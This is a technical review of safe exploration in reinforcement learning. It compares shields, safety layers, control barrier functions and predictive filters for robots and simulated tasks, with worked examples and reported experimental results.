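The last test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and position tracking made control harder. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator, and SOOPER continued training on the car. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and, on average, satisfied the cost constraint throughout. This is direct evidence that an agent with an exploration bonus can learn safely on hardware, though the task was short and the prior policy was informative.

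### When the model is overconfident

The safety guarantees do not hold if the true safety values lie outside the range the model treats as plausible. In the strip example, suppose the safety value can change by 2 per metre, but the algorithm assumes at most 1. A measured value of 1 then guarantees safety only within half a metre, but the robot certifies a full metre and may hit something 0.8 metres away. More measurements at the starting point would not correct this, because the algorithm takes the maximum rate of change as given. Murali and colleagues used the same maximum rate for random grids and for Mars, which suggests they did not derive it from the terrain.

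In ActSafe, an error can also spread. If the model underestimates the pessimistic cost of one policy, ActSafe can use that policy to certify others that are even less safe. In SOOPER, an underestimate makes the handover happen too late. Suppose the robot has broken one vase out of a budget of two, and the model predicts a future cost of 0.6 when it is really 1.5. The robot continues, although its expected total is 2.5, which is over budget. Tracking the actual cost reveals the mistake only after the damage has happened.

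ActSafe and SOOPER use the same model uncertainty to set both the safety margin added to predicted cost and the exploration bonus. Where the model is overconfident, the margin is too small to keep the agent out of unsafe states, and the agent also has too little incentive to collect the data that would correct the model. An underconfident model is safer but inefficient, because ActSafe's safe set barely grows and SOOPER keeps switching to its prior policy.

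As and colleagues trained ActSafe in a simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor gearing and the floor's friction. Without pessimism and the log barrier, it didn't always stay safe after the change. Pessimism helped it adapt safely but sometimes reduced its reward.

Researchers often set margin widths by hand, even when a theorem provides a formula. In their experiments, Wachi and Sui fixed the relevant parameter at 2, which by their definition of the interval gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls below such a lower limit about 8% of the time. Murali and colleagues ran SNO-MDP with a wider margin of about two standard deviations, and it still entered one unsafe cell on the Martian map. A single violation isn't enough to identify the cause, but it shows that a cell certified as safe can be unsafe when the settings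 don't come from the theory.

Calibration is harder to establish for neural networks. For image tasks, ActSafe's set of plausible dynamics consists of the few networks in its ensemble, and the true dynamics are almost certainly not among them. Networks trained on the same data can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that ensemble disagreement was a reliable measure of uncertainty in its experiments, but this finding is limited to those tasks and doesn't establish the calibration that the proof assumes.

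Engineers can check calibration by comparing predictions with new observations. About 95% of the observations should fall within the model's 95% intervals, and standard methods can widen the intervals if they don't. However, an agent that explores safely collects its observations with policies it has already certified. A good result therefore gives little evidence about calibration in the unfamiliar states just outside the safe set, where the next expansion depends on accurate margins.

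## Shields that block unsafe actions

ActSafe and SOOPER learn their own models, and their protection fails where those models are overconfident. A shield usually starts from a model that the designer supplies. Before training, a program uses this model to find actions that could make violating the safety rule unavoidable. The shield blocks those actions from the first episode, however large the agent's exploration bonus is.

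### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shield construction with the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and must learn to keep the water warm using little energy. The safety rule requires that the tank never run dry or fill up completely, and that the valve stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

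The first step is to translate the rule into an automaton, a diagram whose states record the history needed to check the rule. Here, the states record how long ago the valve last moved, and an error state represents a violation.

The second step is to define an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment might do. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The abstraction needs no probabilities, and it can omit energy use, which is left to the agent.

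The third step combines the two into a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the abstraction permits. A program starts with all states in which the rule is still unbroken. It removes every state from which the environment can force the agent out of the remaining set, whatever the agent does. Each removal can leave other states without a safe way forward, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, from which the agent can always keep the rule.

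If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the level can rise to 96, 98 and then 100 litres before the valve may close again. The program first removes the state "98 litres with one more second open", then "96 litres with two more seconds open", and finally rules out opening the valve at 94 litres. Opening at 93 litres is safe because the level reaches at most 99. By the same reasoning, the agent may close the valve at 4 litres but not at 3, since the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

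The last step turns the winning region into a list of allowed actions. If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ is the latest observation and $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the list is

$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}.$$

The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing a shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule if the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation.

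The guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct. If the pump can actually deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. The construction also counts every state that the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent, so the shield may block nothing once the environment behaves unexpectedly. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of shielding, but an unavoidable one, because without a model nobody can know which actions are safe in which states.

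### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. Post-posed shields also work with a finished policy that was not designed to use a shield. Filters for continuous actions correct the agent's choice in a similar way.

When a post-posed shield blocks an action, it must substitute another. In the basic version, the replacement for each situation is arbitrary but fixed. In an improved version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

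Standard learning algorithms still converge under either kind of shield if the agent can see the shield's state. In the tank, the agent needs to see more than the water level, because at 50 litres the shield allows the agent to close the valve if it has been open for three seconds but not if it has been open for only one. A post-posed shield must also choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training.

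In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and did not affect how well the agent learned.

### A novelty bonus on a blocked action

These agents explored by choosing some actions at random, so the experiments do not test a novelty bonus. The following calculation is analysis, not an experimental result.

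Suppose a robot comes to the same doorway 100 times. It can go left, right or forward, but the shield blocks forward because a vase is in the way. Each action has a bonus of $10/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the robot's count for that action. The robot proposes the action with the highest bonus after any penalty and breaks ties at random. If it proposes forward, a post-posed shield sends it left.

| What happens to a blocked proposal | Moves left / right | What the robot learns about forward |
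|---|---|---|
| Only the executed action counts | 99 / 1 | Nothing, so it keeps proposing it |
| The proposed and executed actions both count | 50 / 50 | It seems to lead where left leads |
| A preemptive shield hides forward | 50 / 50 | Nothing, but it can't propose it |
| Only the executed action counts, with a penalty of 5 | 96 / 4 | The penalty is smaller than the bonus |
| Only the executed action counts, with a penalty of 10 | 50 / 50 | It is not worth proposing |

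In the first row, the count for forward stays at zero and its bonus at 10. After one move to the right, the bonus for right drops to 7.1, so the robot then proposes forward on every visit and the shield sends it left. The vase is safe, but the robot hardly explores the room on the right, which it was free to enter. Ranking the actions would solve this, because the shield would then execute the safe action with the higher bonus.

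In one of the two methods that Alshiekh and colleagues describe for crediting a blocked proposal, the proposal receives the reward that the executed action earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid the blocked action, and its final policy may include it, which is harmless only while the shield is in place. In the example, crediting the proposal also reduces its bonus. But the count for forward then overstates what the agent knows, because fifty blocked proposals provide no information about what happens when the robot drives forward. If the agent also uses its counts to estimate danger, it should keep a separate count of executed actions.

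The other way is to penalise the agent for proposing an action that the shield blocks. The final policy can still choose unsafe actions, so this method also needs the shield to stay in place. If the agent receives a novelty bonus, either the penalty must outweigh the highest bonus of the whole run, or each blocked proposal must count as a try of that action so that its bonus fades.

A penalty can also keep the agent away from good routes that pass close to danger. In a test by Alshiekh and colleagues on a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that received penalties or submitted a single action found a worse one.

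Hiding the blocked action avoids these problems, provided the agent also excludes that action when it estimates the value of a state. Otherwise the robot may value the doorway for a bonus it can never collect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 10 at the doorway is still worth about 9 from ten steps away, so the robot would keep coming back.

In the example, the agent adds the bonus before it chooses an action, as a planner does. Many agents receive the bonus only after they act, so they never receive it for a blocked action. They may still propose that action repeatedly if its initial value estimate was high, or if a neural network has learned high values for similar actions that the shield allows.

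### Probabilistic shields

If other robots move at random, almost any action might lead to a collision, and a shield that allows no risk may leave the agent with nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. For each action $a$, their program computes $v(a)$, the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps after taking $a$. If $v^*$ is the risk of the safest action, the shield allows $a$ when

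$$\delta\, v(a) \le v^*.$$

The threshold $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the limit is 2%, but if the safest has a risk of 40%, the limit is 80%. If some action has no risk at all, any threshold above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk.

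A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) also uses an absolute limit $\lambda$ on $v(a)$, and allows only the safest action if no action is within the limit.

Neither threshold works like a cost budget for an episode, because small risks can add up. The value $v(a)$ is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible after $a$, but the agent may take another risk at the next step. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter alternative based on the worst later choices, but it may block every action.

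One shield looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of the time with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it never won either way. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shield still improved the average score. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

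A strict threshold limits exploration as well as risk. In a two-player version of the game Snake, Könighofer and colleagues found that a 1% threshold led to slightly lower rewards during training than a 50% threshold. The stricter shield kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave its opponent time to win.

Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and restoring the old threshold once it improves again. If the agent also receives a novelty bonus, the designer should measure progress by task reward alone. The bonus shrinks as the agent gets to know the environment, and if it counted towards progress, that decline alone would loosen the shield.

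Computing the probabilities takes a long time in large problems. Jansen and colleagues leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as which dots remain in Pac-Man, and this cuts one model of the game from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield for their largest maze still took about six hours to compute. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the risks during the game, while the snake moves towards the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues also note that the software tool Tempest can construct several types of shield for probabilistic environments, so engineers no longer have to program each type themselves.

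### Removing the shield after training

An engineer may want to train an agent with a shield and then remove the shield, for example because it is too restrictive. Two groups tested this in 2022 and reached different conclusions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used six grid-based tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and rarely earns a reward. In one, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. This requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

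Training lasted 5,000 episodes. In the removal tests, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000, after which Carr and colleagues either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six tasks:

| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
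| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

When Carr and colleagues phased out the shield after initial training, their agents remained nearly safe. When they switched it off suddenly, the agents had about half as many violations as agents that never had a shield, so the claim in their summary that agents remain safe after initial training with a shield is too strong.

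Könighofer and colleagues found the opposite in Snake. They rewarded an agent for eating apples and for winning. It could also win by cutting off its opponent, which gave it a reason to take risks. They trained it for 270,000 steps in four ways, two of which included a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked. They then played 1,000 games with each final policy, both with and without a shield.

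| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield (1% limit) | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties (1% limit) | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties (50% limit) | 741 | 925 |

When tested with a shield, the four policies did about equally well. When tested without one, the agent that had trained without a shield won the most games and had the fewest collisions. Penalties for blocked actions helped the agents trained with a shield, but not enough to match the unshielded agent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalises an action that could lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalised for the collision itself. The link between action and harm may be harder to learn from the shield's penalties.

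The two studies differ most clearly in whether the agents kept learning after the shield was removed. Carr and colleagues' agents did, so they could correct their mistakes, and phasing out the shield let them do so while it still prevented most violations. Könighofer and colleagues tested finished policies that had never experienced a collision and had no chance to learn from one.

How shielded training compares with unshielded training also depends on the task. In Carr and colleagues' pursuit task, an unshielded agent acting at random reached the exit in only about 1% of episodes. In another task, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a safe corner and never headed for the goal. A shield helps such agents survive long enough to find the reward. In Snake, apples provide frequent rewards, so an unshielded agent can learn both the task and its dangers. Neither study separates these explanations.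 Phasing out the shield in Snake while the agent continues to learn would be a direct test.

A count-based bonus would make suddenly removing a shield more dangerous. If only executed actions count, every action the shield has always blocked still has its full bonus when the shield is removed, so the agent would have the strongest incentive to try those actions. This is again an inference, but it suggests setting the bonus to zero before removing a shield.

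### Dynamic shielding

Designers often have no model of the environment to build a shield from. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) presents a way to learn one during training. The program stores the agent's past sequences of actions and outcomes as a tree, then merges branches that look alike. If an action led to a crash in one merged branch, the shield can block that action in the other before the agent tries it there.

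Merging branches too readily can make safe actions look dangerous, especially when data is scarce. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two branches only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and outcomes. They also presume an untried action is safe until there is evidence against it, because otherwise the shield would block most exploration at the start.

Because the shield lets untried actions through, it can't prevent the first accident of a new kind. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, after the agent has explored all available actions in sufficiently long episodes. A novelty bonus would make early accidents more likely because it favours untried actions.

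In seven simulated tasks, dynamic shielding led to fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour than either unshielded training or an earlier method that also learns its model. In a car-racing task, it cut these episodes by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a small grid world with a second robot moving at random, it cut them only from 6,996 to 5,623.

The final policies earned the highest reward in five of the seven tasks. In a taxi simulation, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% without a shield to 100% with one. In the grid world, that share fell from 80% to 73%, and the reward also fell. Waga and colleagues think the shield blocked some useful exploration there because it had generalised too far from past accidents.

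### Adaptive probabilistic shielding

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume it is known which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. As the agent collects data, a program estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

A robust shield blocks an action if the highest risk in its range of possible risks exceeds a fixed limit, while an optimistic shield blocks it only if the lowest does. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows only those whose estimated safety is close to that of the safest action.

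A robust shield can keep blocking an action because there is little data on it, since the agent can't collect that data while the action is blocked. OptPess-LP avoids this by mixing uncertain behaviour with a safe prior policy. Brorholt and colleagues instead let the agent ignore the shield 5% of the time and choose at random from all actions.

These random choices supply the missing data, but the shield doesn't check them. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent makes five of them on average, and the chance of making none is 0.6%. The 5% rate is also fixed, so it doesn't fall when the possible harm is greater. Brorholt and colleagues accept that some violations during training may be unavoidable, since learning which actions are safe can require taking risks.

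The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, robust shields did not always lead to the safest final policies. The agent had found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data about it. The shield then kept the agent on that route because less familiar alternatives looked riskier, even where they may have been safer.

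Updating the shield more often did not reliably improve safety. When Brorholt and colleagues recomputed it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of episodes in which the final aircraft policy was unsafe rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. In a task that rewarded the agent for visiting checkpoints near a dangerous gravity well, the same change lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward fell from 12.92 to −2.32. Each update can change which actions are available, so the agent effectively has to adapt to a new environment.

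The number of steps the shield looked ahead mattered even more in some tasks. In one environment, the agent had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it was always safe, though its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Near the gravity well, lengthening the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

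## Filters that correct continuous actions

A shield can check every available action when there are only a few, such as left, right and forward. A robot that sets two wheel speeds has infinitely many possible actions, so a safety filter checks only the action the policy proposes and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with the nearest safe action.

### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for physical systems in which a measured quantity has to stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Let $c$ be the current reading and $C$ the limit. Their model predicts the next reading as

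$$c' \approx c + g\cdot a,$$

where $a$ is the action and the vector $g$ describes how strongly each component of the action raises the reading. A small neural network computes $g$ from the current state. Dalal and colleagues fit it to records of single steps by minimising the squared error of its predictions. The records can come from any earlier controller, including a human operator.

The filter looks for the action $a^*$ closest to $a$ that satisfies $c + g\cdot a^* \le C$. If the proposed action already satisfies this, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest way there runs directly against $g$, so $a^* = a - \lambda g$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Substituting this into $c + g\cdot a^* = C$ gives the value of $\lambda$, and the two cases combine into

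$$a^* = a - \max\left(0,\; \frac{g\cdot a + c - C}{g\cdot g}\right) g.$$

Here $\lambda$ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter recalculates it at every step from the model's prediction instead of adjusting it only after the safety cost exceeds its limit.

Suppose $g = (2, 0)$, the reading is 0.5, the limit is 1 and the policy proposes $(1, 0.5)$. The predicted reading is 2.5, which is 1.5 above the limit. Dividing this excess by $g\cdot g = 4$ gives a multiplier of 0.375, so the filter subtracts $(0.75, 0)$ and executes $(0.25, 0.5)$. The predicted reading is then 1. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the reading.

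With several limits, the formula is exact only if at most one of them forces a correction. The filter computes a multiplier for each limit and applies only the largest, so it can violate a limit when two require corrections at once, as in a corner. For example, suppose two readings are both 0.5 with a limit of 1, and each component of the action is added to a different reading. If the policy proposes $(1, 0.9)$, the filter corrects only the first component and executes $(0.5, 0.9)$, which takes the second reading to 1.4. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearest of several walls as a single reading, and report that corners caused no trouble in their tests.

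The filter was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball towards a shifting target, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls to a fixed target. Because a one-step model cannot account for momentum, the filter's limits were set inside the real boundaries. For instance, the ball could move between 0 and 1, but the filter was set to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9.

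In ten runs of each task, the filtered agent never crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues also penalised an unfiltered agent for coming near the walls. They tested six widths for the penalised zone, and a substantial share of episodes still ended in a violation at every width. In the spaceship tasks, only the filtered agent learned to reach the target, because the other agents kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode, before they found the reward.

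The violation counts come from test episodes run after each training episode. They exclude another warm-up period, the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the filter's data. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would have a conservative backup controller take over at that point.

The filter's performance depended more on how they collected this data than on how accurately the model predicted it. When the agent repeated one random action for a whole episode, the model predicted readings better than when the agent drew a new action at each step, but the filter worked worse. A low average prediction error is therefore not enough to show that a filter is safe.

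### Control barrier functions

The safety layer lets a reading go all the way to its limit in one step. A control barrier function restricts how fast the remaining margin can shrink. It is a function $h(s)$ of the state that is zero or positive where the state is safe. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed filters based on such functions with cars in mind. For a robot that acts in discrete steps, the condition is

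$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\zeta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \zeta \le 1,$$

so $h$ may fall by at most the fraction $\zeta$ per step. Applying the condition $t$ times gives

$$h(s_t) \ge (1-\zeta)^t\,h(s_0).$$

If the robot starts in a safe state, the right-hand side never becomes negative, so the robot stays safe for as long as the condition holds. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and $h$ equal to the distance from a vase, a robot 1 metre away may move at most 0.5 metres closer in the first step, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third.

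The safety layer is the special case $h = C - c$ with $\zeta = 1$. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the reading in the worked example could rise by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the filter would execute $(0.125, 0.5)$.

For a barrier function to be valid, every safe state must also have at least one action that satisfies the condition. Distance alone doesn't meet this requirement for a heavy robot. A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the vase, no action can prevent a collision, even though the distance is still positive. Subtracting the stopping distance from $h$ fixes this, because the state then counts as unsafe and the filter has to slow the robot earlier. A valid function is much harder to find for a walking robot.

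### Barrier filters with a learned model

To apply the condition, a filter has to predict the next state. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, start from a rough model and learn its error during training:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + B(s_t)\,a_t + e(s_t).$$

The designer supplies $f$ and $B$, and a Gaussian process estimates the error $e$ with a mean $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$. Cheng and colleagues use barrier functions of the form $h(s) = p\cdot s + q$. The condition is then linear in the action, and the filter can find the smallest correction $u$ by solving a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

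$$\min_{u,\,z\ge 0}\; \|u\|^2 + Kz \quad\text{subject to}$$

$$p\cdot\big(f(s) + B(s)(a+u) + \mu(s)\big) + q - k\,|p|\cdot\sigma(s) \;\ge\; (1-\zeta)\,h(s) - z,$$

with the corrected action also within the limits of the motors. The term with $k$ is a safety margin that grows with the model's uncertainty. The variable $z$ gives way when no possible action satisfies the condition, and the huge weight $K$ keeps it at zero otherwise. If $z$ never exceeds 0.1 and $\zeta = 0.5$, $h$ can fall to −0.2, so the robot may end up slightly outside the safe region.

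Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections, and they add its output to the policy's. The next policy update then starts from the actions actually taken, and the filter has less to correct. Suppose a driving policy proposes to hit an obstacle and the filter steers the car around it. Without the second network, the update would search for improvements near the proposed collision, although the car never drove that way.

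One test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. Two learning algorithms stayed within the limit throughout training with the filter but violated it severely without the filter. In a second task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars and had to keep at least 2 metres from the others. No filtered run violated this limit, whereas almost all unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, but the filter still kept it safe.

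The theorem behind the method is less well supported than these results. It states that the system stays safe for a whole run with probability $1-\delta$, but the suggested margin of $k=2$ gives 95% confidence only in each individual prediction. If the errors were independent, 100 consecutive predictions would all fall within their intervals only 0.6% of the time. Most misses are harmless, because the state is far from the limit or the error is in the safe direction. A policy that keeps the system close to the limit loses much of this protection.

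### Predictive safety filters

A designer who has no barrier function can instead have the filter search for a plan that leads to a safe region. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) requires a terminal safe set, a region where a known simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, this might be the set of states in which it is standing still away from the vases. At every step, the filter looks for a plan of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, stays within all limits and ends in the terminal set.

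If the filter finds such a plan, the robot takes its first action and keeps the rest as a backup. Suppose the policy proposes full speed towards the vases. If the robot can do that for one step and still brake in time, the filter allows it. At the next step, full speed may leave too little room to brake, so the filter finds the fastest first action that still lets the robot stop. If it finds no plan, the robot carries out the remaining $N-1$ actions of the previous plan.

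With a perfect model, the backup always works. To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the limits for later steps of the plan. The fraction removed $i$ steps ahead is

$$m_i = m\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $m$ depends on the size of the errors to allow for and $\rho$ on how quickly the controller can correct them. With their settings of $m = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the plan may use 98% of the permitted range one step ahead, 80% ten steps ahead and 62% twenty steps ahead. The filter also rejects plans that pass through regions where the model's uncertainty is above a threshold.

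Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated an agent that had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without going beyond 185. The agent started with data only from near the bottom and succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can bring the system to a state where a predictive filter finds no valid plan. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. This helps after a small error, but it can't undo damage already done.

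### What a novelty bonus does to a filter

None of these filter experiments adds a novelty bonus, so we can only infer its effect from how the filters work. A filter's model is usually least accurate where the robot has the least data, and a novelty bonus rewards the robot for visiting those places.

Suppose the safety layer learned on carpet that $g = (2, 0)$, but the floor behind the vases is polished and the true value is $(3, 0)$. The filter still corrects $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0.5)$, and the reading rises to 1.25 instead of 1. If an agent that pursues only its task spends 1% of its steps on the polished floor and one that seeks novelty spends 30% there, the second encounters this error 30 times as often. An engineer who measured the filter's failure rate with the first agent would badly underestimate it for the second.

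The bonus can also hold the robot at the edge of the safe region. If the most novel floor lies behind the vases, the policy keeps proposing to drive forward. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the barrier filter lets the robot cover half the remaining distance at each step, so a robot that starts 1 metre away is about 3 centimetres from the vases after five steps. An error of 4 centimetres, which would break nothing in the middle of the room, then breaks a vase. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any bonus. Under the first, untrained policy, their pendulum moved to the edge of the safe region and stayed there, because the filter made only the smallest correction needed.

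The filter also concentrates executed actions on the boundary. In the safety layer example, it reduces any first component above 0.25 to 0.25. If the policy draws that component evenly between 0 and 1, three-quarters of the executed actions have a first component of 0.25, and the robot collects little data about other values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing. Proposals of 0.3 and 1 lead to the same executed action and reward, so the agent gets no signal that 1 is much further from safety than 0.3.

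A novelty bonus that depends on executed actions or visited states also doesn't distinguish between the proposed actions that led the robot to the edge. The bonus fades as the robot waits there, which eventually gives the policy an incentive to explore elsewhere.

### Wider margins and lost coverage

A margin that grows with uncertainty, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' filter, counteracts the first of these effects, because it keeps the robot further from hazards where the model is poor. It also keeps the robot away from floor that is perfectly safe. Suppose the robot can move any distance $a$ towards a vase in one step and the model's uncertainty about its next position is $\sigma$. At distance $h$, the barrier condition with a margin of $k\sigma$ becomes

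$$a \le \zeta h - k\sigma,$$

so the robot can move closer only while $h$ is greater than $k\sigma/\zeta$. The table shows the consequences for a corridor 3 metres wide with vases along both sides, with $k = 2$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and the same uncertainty everywhere:

| Uncertainty (m) | Closest approach (m) | Share of the width the robot can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 73% |
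| 0.3 | 1.2 | 20% |

If the uncertainty is above 0.375 metres, the filter can find no action that satisfies the condition for both rows of vases, even in the middle of the corridor. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) builds a barrier filter from confidence bounds on unknown dynamics. It proves that the system stays safe with high probability if the filter is strictly feasible, meaning that some action satisfies its constraint with a margin.

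Driving in the usable strip can widen it, as in safe-set expansion, but a general novelty bonus is not designed for that. It may lead the robot to prefer an unfamiliar corner where it learns nothing about the corridor. A bonus for uncertainty along the edge of the strip would be more useful, provided the model's $\sigma$ is reliable there.

### Dyna-SAuR

A filter can also learn to avoid uncertain regions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm in which an ensemble of neural networks learns the dynamics from an initial dataset. A state-action pair counts as certain if the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about the next state is below a threshold. The designer has to specify which states are failures but doesn't supply a barrier function or a physical model.

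A separate network, the filter policy, learns to draw a line through the space of actions and permit only those on one side, where $w\cdot a \ge b$. Its output is a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, which determines the line:

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = \big(2\|u\|_2 - 1\big)\,\|w\|_1.$$

The direction of $u$ determines which side is safe, and its length determines how much the filter blocks. For a single motor command between −1 and 1, $u = 0.25$ permits commands of −0.5 or higher, while $u = 0.75$ permits only commands of 0.5 or higher.

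The filter policy trains entirely in the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the simulated system stays in the region where it is safe and the model's predictions are certain, and a large penalty for leaving that region, which ends the simulated run. Another reward term favours short vectors $u$, so that the filter blocks no more than it needs to. The control policy then learns in the real environment behind this filter. The data this policy collects improves the model, which enlarges the region of certain predictions, and the algorithm trains a less restrictive filter for the next round.

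Eisele and colleagues tested this in ten runs on each of two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a goal near its physical limits. The initial data was far from the goal, so the certain region had to expand considerably. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. In the second task, which used a two-legged walker with a 17-dimensional state, Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as a standard multiplier method. On both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. One of these had no safety mechanism and earned more reward than all the safe methods.

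The comparison starts after the initial data collection. The two methods that couldn't use stored data got the same number of practice steps in the environment, and failures during those steps didn't count.

The filter also limited coverage in the walker task. The certain region grew less than in the cart task, and the walker's performance stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider this a limitation and propose exploring actively to improve the dynamics model. An uncertainty bonus would encourage this exploration, while the filter would block actions that lead too far into uncertain regions. They have not tested this combination.

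### Whether filters spoil exploration

As and colleagues object that a filter may keep an agent safe but can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration", so it does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. For example, suppose a robot's policy proposes driving straight ahead into a vase, and the smallest safe correction is to brake. If the policy ignores the filter and keeps proposing the same action, the robot stays in front of the vase forever. Driving around the vase would take a large turn, which the filter never chooses because braking is closer to the proposed action.

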